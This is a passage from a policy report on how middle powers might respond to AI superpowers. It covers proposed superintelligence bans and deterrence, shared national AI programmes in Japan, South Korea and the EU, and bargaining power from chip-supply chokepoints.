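The critic also argued that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years off, they would accept huge economic losses to get it first. Amadori agreed that the point was reasonable and said it was why the agreement includes self-defence. Economic measures might slow the superpowers enough for middle powers to organise military deterrence, which Amadori thinks has "a good chance of being effective". This is the least convincing of Amadori's replies, because the military threat is the hardest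 part of the plan to believe.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers would use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Delaney examines their strategy paper in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Most middle powers couldn't credibly threaten such attacks against a country with nuclear weapons and much larger armed forces. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to define which experiment would trigger their use, and a nuclear threat can't be carried out gradually. A threat of cyberattack would be more believable, though an attack would still invite retaliation. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and applying that to research would be a large step. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit that their measures depart from established custom, and justify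 them by the risk that one country's lead becomes permanent.

MIRI's treaty also allows force as a last resort. MIRI's *Summary* describes a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. This threat is more credible than the one in the middle-power plan because both superpowers would be making it against weaker states. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, and that a coalition would have to make building it physically impossible. If so, the middle-power plan would probably fail, since a coalition without the superpowers can do little except deter.

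The two superpowers might still choose to stop for their own reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, where racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. If the states think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, each does better to pause. If they think it less bad, and especially if they are nearly level, the fear of being overtaken makes both race. In some cases in between, both prefer a joint pause but don't trust each other. In others, the leader would pause and the laggard would race.

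In the model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause more likely, so middle powers could help if they could credibly promise to deny the winner some of its gains. But states tend to race more as they become more certain that they can build superintelligence, which supports the critic's point about timing. The model has only two players, so it can't show whether a third group could change the result. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

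Better algorithms are a problem for any ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that in the long run they will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so steering its development may be more feasible than restricting it. MIRI would address this with its ban on research, but middle powers couldn't enforce that ban in American or Chinese laboratories, so their coalition couldn't solve the problem until the superpowers joined.

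Few governments accept that superintelligence is as dangerous as the coalition's advocates believe. Even Stubb and Støre don't go that far. Amadori thinks awareness campaigns could change opinion, because most people don't know that companies are trying to build superintelligence and wouldn't like it if they did. Polls give this some support. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But people who agree with that in a poll may still oppose an embargo on their country's largest trading partner.

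### Lawmakers' support and governments' refusals

No government had endorsed either agreement by early December 2026. A ban has more support in parliaments. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support it and to build "a coalition of the willing" through the G20. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

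In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Campaigners have also asked for steps that one country could take alone. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders at the UN, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before development and release, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted every country to halt recursive self-improvement, which a middle power could do only within its own borders.

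Miotti's recent articles give the United States the leading role. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June, urged Washington to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement. In September, after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* called for "a coalition of strong countries" that would start with bilateral agreements and use the West's control of chips to check compliance. He was writing partly for American readers, which may explain the emphasis, but this version needs the support of the US government, and the original plan was meant to work without it.

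## Building national and shared capacity

A state that builds its own AI capacity depends much less on other governments than one that seeks a treaty against superintelligence, which can't work until the governments least likely to sign it do so. It can fund a model, a data centre or a robotics programme without agreement from the US or China, although it will almost certainly have to buy American chips. Supporters of this approach believe that AI capability gives a state influence, so it should secure its own AI before trying to govern anyone else's. They disagree about how much of the technology a state needs to own.

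### Why capability might come first

A country that runs its hospitals and factories on American models can lose access to them at short notice, but one that avoids those models to stay independent may see its companies and armed forces fall behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo on "bridge powers" from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls these outcomes "dependency" and "weakness". It argues that states that can't build frontier models or get the hardware to train them will have to choose between the two. In August 2026, South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, gave a similar reason for building Korean models, saying that countries were now using export controls to put themselves first, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

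A domestic model can help a government negotiate with its American supplier even if the model isn't the best in the world. The government can turn down bad terms if it could manage without the supplier, even with some difficulty, but not if its hospitals would stop working.

The memo gives two reasons not to rely on open-weight models, which look like a cheaper way to get the same protection because nobody can take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. First, some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, bars most military applications. Second, once open models become good enough to be dangerous, security agencies in the United States and China will probably press companies to stop releasing them. Countries would keep their old models, but these would fall further behind the closed ones.

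Still, influence does not always require capability. The EU persuaded most leading developers to sign its code of practice although almost none of them is European. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that even this influence will last. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that foreign rules for American developers work best while few politicians notice them. Once a rule becomes a real burden, the developer can ask the US administration to intervene, and European governments have reason to fear retaliation. He also thinks AI safety campaigners damage their own cause when they ask a small country to use its limited influence for the benefit of the whole world, because its government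 then stops listening to them on other subjects.

Leicht wants these campaigners to start from each country's national interest. Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich middle powers that have prepared badly, so governments there have a selfish reason to pay for defences. They also face an economic danger that the United States doesn't. If AI replaces American workers, the US government can tax the companies that profit and share out the money, but if it replaces workers in a middle power, that income may go to the United States. Leicht accepts that this work might make governments less interested in safety regulation for now, but he thinks a stronger group of middle powers might later influence how companies develop AI.

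The Call for Control counts against part of his argument, because the leaders of 20 countries asked for joint limits on other countries' companies. But none of them promised a law, which is roughly what he would expect. He also doesn't conclude that Europe should build a frontier model, which he considers economically unwise.

### Sovereignty without a frontier model

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four routes to sovereign AI, none of which requires a state to build a frontier model alone.

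A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain. ASML and TSMC are the standard examples. This takes foresight, since nobody knows which suppliers will matter in the 2030s. A state can also lose the companies it has developed. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. At the time, many people saw the sale as a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two areas and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers.

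The United Arab Emirates chose to align with a superpower. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant AI data centres, and offered capital, energy and a useful location in return for access to advanced models. Alignment is quick and spares a country much of the cost of developing its own AI. But the junior partner has little protection if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to give up technology from the rival superpower. Chatham House recommends written guarantees of access that specify when either party may suspend them.

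Sharing capacity means pooling money and rules with other states. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, research programmes and the AI Act. Chatham House says the EU won't lead at the AI frontier and that its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. It suggests smaller groups might coordinate more easily. Nordic countries, for instance, could invest together in data centres that benefit from a cold climate.

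Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips and American cloud services while also working with domestic firms such as SoftBank and paying for Japanese-language models for government use. A government that hedges needs engineers who can combine products from several suppliers, and purchasing rules that prevent it from being locked in to any one of them. The suppliers may all come to distrust a customer that deals with their rivals. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries like Japan and Singapore, which have deep technical expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. A country facing such a threat might need to align instead.

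*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts more weight on using AI than on owning it. It argues that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most purposes if a hospital, farm or shipyard uses it well. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that could later admit allies in Europe and Asia. The two countries would jointly fund military AI projects that are ready for use, buy systems together, and test them against shared standards in realistic exercises. They would also exchange specialists, and Canada would copy Britain's higher civil-service pay for AI experts.

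Safety matters in this plan because people won't accept AI in clinics and armies unless they trust it. Even a government with little interest in catastrophic risk therefore has a reason to pay for testing, and common certificates would create a larger market for companies in both countries. But the testing covers only systems that Britain and Canada buy, so it would do nothing about a model that escapes during training in California. The plan also depends on somebody continuing to supply good models, and the commentary lists Google DeepMind, the company whose sale Chatham House regrets, among Britain's strengths.

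### Pooling what no state can afford alone

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea own more of their AI, but only selected parts of it. Under its plan for "modular sovereignty", they would share the expensive parts, including large training runs, computing infrastructure, testing and some datasets. Each country and its companies would control the applications they built on top. They would keep using American products and cheap Chinese open-weight models where they could do so securely.

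Brookings proposes concentrating on industrial and physical AI, such as robots and the systems that run factories or power grids. American companies are less dominant there than in chatbots and office software, and Japanese and European manufacturers have years of data from their own machines. Under federated training, each factory trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the resulting changes, so competitors can cooperate without handing over raw data.

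China is a much stronger rival in this field. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. Brookings concludes that the coalition would lose if it competed on price, and should instead sell to buyers that care which country's law governs the supplier, such as hospitals, railways, ports, water systems and armed forces.

Governments would create the demand by promising a fixed share of their purchases in these areas for several years. European suppliers could bid in Japan and South Korea, and Japanese and South Korean suppliers could bid in Europe. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1% would be worth €20 billion. A company with a firm contract can borrow against it, and early use would produce more data for the next model. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign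 suppliers. Brookings would rely on the security exceptions in those rules, which would be easier to defend for a power grid than for a school's office software.

The shared projects would need rules that discourage members from leaving. Countries would get access in proportion to what they contribute, a supermajority would approve major spending, and members that stopped contributing would lose their subsidised compute and reserved markets. Brookings contrasts the aircraft maker Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure. Airbus had capital, binding orders and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and produced no competitor to the American cloud companies.

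The Oxford Martin memo goes further and proposes that bridge powers build a frontier model together. Its economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can split that cost. Each country can then run the model for its own users and keep control of sensitive uses. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

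The memo estimates how much the largest projects would cost:

| Projected cost, US dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | 3 billion | 5.7 billion | 10.8 billion | 20.6 billion |

These projections extend past growth, in which the cost of a training run multiplied by 2.4 each year and the cost of a cluster by 1.9. They leave out salaries and the many failed experiments behind a successful model, and they may be far too low. The memo notes that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted runs of $5–10 billion by 2026.

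The partnership would have a few central laboratories, with data centres and other contributions spread among its members. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff in return for licences, much as states contribute to CERN, the European physics laboratory, in proportion to their means. Appointed managers would take quick decisions under the members' oversight. They would bet on methods that need less scale, such as ways to improve reasoning and reliability. Under the memo's proposal, the founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

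The partnership's success depends largely on whether it could gather enough chips and people. In October 2025, the known clusters of the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and more than a million in the United States. The memo forecast that new European sites would fill much of the gap. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it is a poor guide to how many the partnership could recruit.

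### Three programmes under way

Japan has the most concrete industrial project. Noetra, a company led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, has 44 investors, most of them Japanese manufacturers, banks and technology firms. It plans a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use computing power from Japanese providers. It aims to have a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and a model for robots that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

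The government's programme behind Noetra is worth one trillion yen (about $6 billion), including 387.3 billion yen in the first year, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Japan wants more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, and Noetra will share its trained models with Japanese developers, according to NVIDIA (2026). Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, called the venture a "last chance" for the country (Stan, 2026).

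South Korea already has competitive models. Its national AI model project began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading frontier models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August 2026 the science ministry kept three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and planned to raise its supply of Nvidia B200 processors from 768 to about 1,000. OhmyNews reports that the best Korean model scored 47 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. It trailed the world's best model by 16 points, down from 19 at the previous evaluation.

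A score of 47 is about 75% of 63, so on this measure the project was still far from its target. The ministry eliminated the developer of Motif 3, the model that scored 47, in an evaluation that gave benchmarks only 40 of the 100 marks and the opinions of experts and users the rest, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The older project is due to choose two finalists in February 2027. The government also plans a separate frontier programme, which should start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). It is unclear how the government will divide the work between them, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says that Korea should pursue both.

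The EU is furthest behind. In February 2025 it announced plans for AI "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The European Commission expected four or five bidders but received 77 proposals for 60 locations. On 30 July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU and national governments would split the public share equally. Eighteen member states will buy computing time together, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

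Only the first phase of the EU's AI gigafactory programme has firm funding. In that phase, the EU can give up to four medium sites €100 million each and up to three larger sites €200 million each, a total of up to €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have yet to agree. A medium site in the first phase needs at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, and must triple that number in the second, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

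Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, moved the deadline to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). EuroHPC has since extended the deadline for the larger sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Oxford Martin memo had assumed five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Brookings doesn't expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

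### Money, chips and national champions

Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the gigafactories' €30 billion in less than three weeks. Noetra's multi-year state funding is slightly less than the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2028. Brookings estimates that even its own industrial plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while European and national programmes can now provide only tens of billions. It proposes joint European borrowing, but admits that the EU would face legal challenges and that its members would have to agree unanimously on new revenue to repay the debt.

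Supporters reply that a coalition doesn't need to match the leaders' spending. The French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. This argument is reasonable for building a factory robot or a model that reads Japanese medical records, but it is weaker for a project meant to stay at the frontier, because the leaders can copy an efficient method and run it on far more chips.

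Europe may also lack customers. Companies considering bids say very few firms want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The tender requires each site to split its capacity equally between training and use, but industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for use. Public money will pay for part of the chips but not for buildings, electricity or staff. Firm government orders of the kind Brookings wants would address the lack of customers more directly than a larger construction subsidy.

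All three programmes depend on American processors. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, following a trade deal with Washington. According to a note in the memo, access to enough computing power "means U.S.-produced GPUs" in practice. Owning the chips is still more secure than renting a model, because a processor already in a Japanese data centre keeps working after an export ban. But a ban could stop Noetra from replacing or expanding its cluster, and Washington could impose one before the first delivery.

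Brookings suggests building joint stockpiles, relying more on Samsung and Japan's Rapidus for manufacturing, and using smaller models that need fewer chips, but acknowledges that these measures wouldn't close the gap. South Korea has taken a small step by pairing Upstage's model with processors from the Korean company FuriosaAI.

Rivalry between countries may be easier to fix than the shortage of chips, but governments have made little progress on it. EU members compete to host the data centres, promote their own companies and secure the jobs. Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer, and neither has joined its programme to the other's or to Europe's. A foreign company could also buy a subsidised national champion. *Airbus for AI*, a proposal for a public alternative, gives the example of Silo, a Finnish AI company that benefited from publicly funded supercomputers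 before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Mistral remains French but relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

### A safer developer or another competitor

The Oxford Martin memo argues that a joint frontier project would make AI safer. Without shareholders demanding quick profits, the project could spend more on reliability and trustworthiness. Many leading researchers dislike working in secretive companies, and the memo predicts that a responsible public laboratory would attract them. This would push other developers to improve their own practices to keep staff. Members would also have more weight in negotiations on global rules because they would have their own model to regulate.

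Leicht reports that many safety advocates have been reluctant to support European compute and frontier models because doing so might add another party to the AI race. He thinks this is a bad reason because it puts the world's interests before a country's own. But the objection also matters to a country that cares only about itself, because an accident with a European model would happen in Europe.

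Parts of the memo add to the worry. It says that latecomers risk lasting weakness, calls for rapid decisions and lists stronger armed forces among the benefits. It also expects that models approaching human ability will speed up AI development, which is close to the recursive self-improvement that alarms Britain's AI Security Institute. Its five design features include a commitment to responsible development but no test that a model must pass before training continues. A partnership that had just spent several billion dollars to catch up would find it hard to stop while its rivals moved ahead.

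Joint ownership could make a dangerous model harder to contain. According to the memo, one advantage of joint ownership is that members with different interests would struggle to withhold the technology from one another. That protects a small member from being cut off by a larger one. But if tests showed that the model could help design a pathogen, one member's objection might not be enough to keep it contained.

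A partnership that stayed behind the leaders would add less to the race, but it would also have less to offer researchers and less influence over American and Chinese companies. Its members would still gain engineers who know from experience how large models fail, and could lend them to public testing institutes. The industrial plan has a better balance of benefits and risks, since a model for rail maintenance adds little to the race for general intelligence. Some of its shared training runs could also serve a frontier project, so members would need to agree in advance how far to scale them and who could stop them.

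## How much bargaining power chips give

Japan, South Korea and the EU need American processors for their AI programmes, but making those processors requires machines, materials and factories in Europe and East Asia. Whether the suppliers could use this as leverage depends on how quickly the United States could replace them and how it could retaliate in the meantime.

### From design to data centre

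Nvidia and a few other American companies design most AI processors, using software that also comes mostly from American firms. A factory then builds each chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects a pattern onto it. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML warns that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss ended the relationship.

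Replacing ASML would probably take a decade or more. It introduced its main EUV line in 2013 and still has no competitor. Even ASML needs years to bring in a new generation of machines. It shipped the first production version of its next one in April 2025 and expects chipmakers to use it in volume from 2027. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China, which has never been able to buy an EUV machine, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The Chinese government hoped to make chips with it by 2028.

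Japan is strongest in materials and in the tools that handle them. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist in 2025, according to the investor-research site Envalith. South Korea's Dongjin Semichem is developing its own EUV photoresist, but the Korean trade publication Digital Today reports that chipmakers using the most advanced machines still struggle to get enough working chips from each wafer without Japanese materials. No single company controls the supply of lithographic materials. TSMC lists five major suppliers, which it doesn't name, so a Japanese cut-off would probably need a government order covering several companies.

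Most of the fabrication happens in Taiwan. TSMC had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Focus Taiwan earlier reported TSMC's share as 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, so the world's dependence on it is still growing. These figures cover all contract chips, and TSMC's share of AI processors is higher.

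TSMC's move abroad gives an idea of how long replacement takes. The company announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process it had been running in Taiwan since 2022. A buyer without TSMC's help would need longer.

The processor then has to be joined to its memory. TSMC does this with a packaging method called CoWoS, which places processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC can't meet demand, and overflow work has gone to Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025*. The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's advanced packaging capacity to grow by about 80% in 2026, so competitors can probably enter this step faster than fabrication. The memory comes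 mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, but the American company Micron also makes it.

| Step | Main supplier | Position | Evidence on replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | Only maker | No competitor since 2013 |
| Optics for those machines | Carl Zeiss SMT, Germany | ASML's only supplier | ASML could not operate without it |
| Photoresist coating tools | Tokyo Electron, Japan | 91% in 2025 | No good estimate |
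| Contract fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | 72.5% in mid-2026 | About four and a half years for TSMC's first Arizona factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Leader, but short of capacity | Industry capacity may grow 80% in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Two of three main makers | An American maker already exists |

The suppliers also depend on one another, which makes it hard to direct a cut-off at one country. Customers in China, Taiwan and South Korea provided almost 80% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the United States was only part of the rest. Most of the machines that print Nvidia's processors are in Taiwan, so to put pressure on American AI companies, the Dutch government would have to stop sales to TSMC, which would harm Taiwan first. A ban on new machines would also take effect slowly, limiting growth without stopping production, because about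 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A ban on servicing existing machines would do harm much sooner.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory behind this kind of power in a 2019 article, "Weaponized Interdependence". They argued that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting to the busiest one. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and Europe.

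In their account, a government needs authority over the hub, and also laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all have export-control systems, so they meet the second condition.

The theory explains who can close a chokepoint, but a government also has to decide whether closing it is worthwhile. The chokepoint usually belongs to a company that depends on the sales the government would stop. Two customers provided 36% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC doesn't name them, but Nvidia and Apple are among its largest customers. A ban also gives every customer, including those it spares, a reason to look for another supplier. A second government may also have authority over the same chokepoint.

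### The foreign direct product rule

The United States has this kind of overlapping authority over much of the chip industry. Its export controls cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods with no American parts.

Under the foreign direct product rule, American law can apply to a product that a foreign company made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The company then needs an American licence to sell the product to the customers or countries that the rule covers. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools. When Washington applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying it, although TSMC is a Taiwanese company and made the chips in Taiwan.

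In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the rule to chip-making equipment made abroad. A Dutch or Korean machine can fall under the rule because it contains a chip made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine contains chips. The department exempted equipment from countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML also makes parts of its systems in California and Connecticut, and reports that it needs both Dutch and American licences for some products.

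The rule lets Washington block a sale but not compel one, so the Dutch government could still refuse to let ASML sell to an American company. But it could not easily let ASML sell its best machines to China instead, as Forethought's plan would require, because it would have to expect Washington to cut off the American parts, software and engineers that Dutch suppliers need. The rule therefore makes it more expensive for a supplier to stop selling to American companies, because the supplier can't easily replace them with Chinese customers.

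### When a threat is believable

In an example with invented numbers, a supplier threatens to cut off a buyer unless the buyer makes a concession worth the same to both sides. The cut-off would cost the buyer 100 a year for the four years it took to replace the supply. It would cost the supplier 30 a year in lost sales, plus any losses from the buyer's retaliation.

If retaliation costs the supplier 20 a year and the supplier carries out its threat, the buyer would lose 400 over the four years and the supplier 200. The buyer would rather give up something worth 300 than lose 400, and the threat is believable because the supplier would accept a loss of 200 to win it. If retaliation costs 90 a year, the supplier would lose 480 and the buyer would still lose 400. Carrying out the threat would then be worthwhile only for something worth more than 480, and the buyer would not give that up to avoid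 losing 400.

The most a supplier can gain from the threat depends on how long the buyer would need to find another supplier. If that took one year, the maximum would fall to 100, however dependent the buyer was on the first day.

| Invented case | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss | Concessions the threat could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years to replace, retaliation of 20 a year | 400 | 200 | Worth 200 to 400 |
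| Four years to replace, retaliation of 90 a year | 400 | 480 | None |
| One year to replace, retaliation of 20 a year | 100 | 50 | Worth 50 to 100 |
| Four years to replace, retaliation of 20 a year, customer stays away for ten | 400 | 380 | Worth 380 to 400 |

The last row includes a cost that the basic example leaves out, because a customer that has paid for an alternative may never come back. If the supplier loses its 30 a year for ten years instead of four, its total loss rises to 380, leaving almost nothing to bargain over.

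Real governments don't know these numbers and often disagree about them. The example also assumes that one side gains as much from a concession as the other loses. A threat works better when a supplier asks for something that it values highly and that the buyer loses little by giving up.

### Japan's curbs on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its rules on exporting three chip-making materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Exporters had to apply for permission for each contract instead of using bulk licences. Haggard and Kim stress that Japan made the paperwork harder and hinted that it could go further, but did not ban anything. South Korean courts had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. Kim (2021) notes that most observers thought Japan was retaliating over such historical disputes, though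 its government denied this.

Japan seemed to have an overwhelming advantage. Its companies supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of two of the three materials, and chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. Japan was risking only a small amount of sales. South Korea imported $5.29 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in June 2019, according to Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported*.

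Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared actual trade with an estimate of trade without the curbs. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 87.9%, but the curbs did not cause a similar fall in exports of the other two materials. One reason may be that Japan granted three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales in December 2019. South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan, though Makioka and Zhang suspect that some of the American supply was Japanese material rerouted through the United States. The South Korean government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to develop domestic production of strategic goods. South Korean output of all three materials then rose, at both Korean companies and Japanese-owned plants.

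A year after the curbs began, Asia Economy reported no major damage to South Korean industry. However, Kwon's *Export Restrictions Backfire on Japanese Companies* cites a finding by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Japan's suppliers had suffered significant losses as Korean producers took over their business.

Hydrogen fluoride was replaceable in about a year, but photoresist was much harder to replace. By 2022 South Korea's drive to make its own materials had stalled and imports from Japan were rising again, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. When Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, South Korea still relied on it for about 70% of its photoresist, according to the headline of Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

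Japan got no quick concession from its export curbs. South Korea threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement and complained to the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, offered to compensate the forced-labour victims from a Korean fund, but he wanted better relations with Tokyo for his own reasons, so the curbs were at most a small part of the reason. Makioka and Zhang conclude that unilateral export controls have limited effect when companies can rearrange their supply chains. That conclusion is right for hydrogen fluoride but less informative about photoresist, which Japan kept selling.

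### Dutch and Japanese controls on tools for China

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. After talks with Washington in January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments extended their controls to less advanced equipment, including some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection tools in January 2025, and the EU copied several of the Dutch controls into its common list that November.

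The United States wanted these controls to slow China's chip industry, not to win a concession from China, and the two governments with the tools agreed to help. China still can't buy an EUV machine, so the most important control has held. But Chinese companies bought many of the machines they could still get. They accounted for 36.1% of ASML's sales in 2024, worth about €10 billion, and 29.1% in 2025. SMIC's sales rose by 20% in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

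China also retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and exports of some rare earth elements in 2025. ASML, which uses rare-earth magnets in its machines, had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers.

China is also trying to shorten the time it would need to replace foreign suppliers. It aims to make 40% of its photoresist by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024, according to press reports that TrendForce (2025) collected. It has published its first testing standard for EUV photoresist and is pushing its chipmakers to favour local suppliers. At the time of those reports, Japan had not cut off photoresist sales to China, though there were rumours that it would.

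Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its 2024 rule on foreign equipment, leaving their own governments in charge of most licences. The exemption is useful, but less valuable than a promise of access to frontier models would be, and the two countries earned it by doing what Washington wanted.

### Taiwan, South Africa and Nexperia

Taiwan has tried using chips against a smaller economy, South Africa. In October 2024 South Africa, which recognises Beijing, told Taiwan to move its representative office from Pretoria to Johannesburg, and in July 2025 it renamed and downgraded the office. On 23 September Taiwan announced that companies would need approval to ship 47 products there, including chips and memory. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called this Taiwan's first use of chips as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

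Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan because South Africa had agreed to talks, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025). The curbs never took effect because the economy ministry had posted the notice only on its own bulletin system and had not yet sent it to the official gazette, which would have started a two-month notice period.

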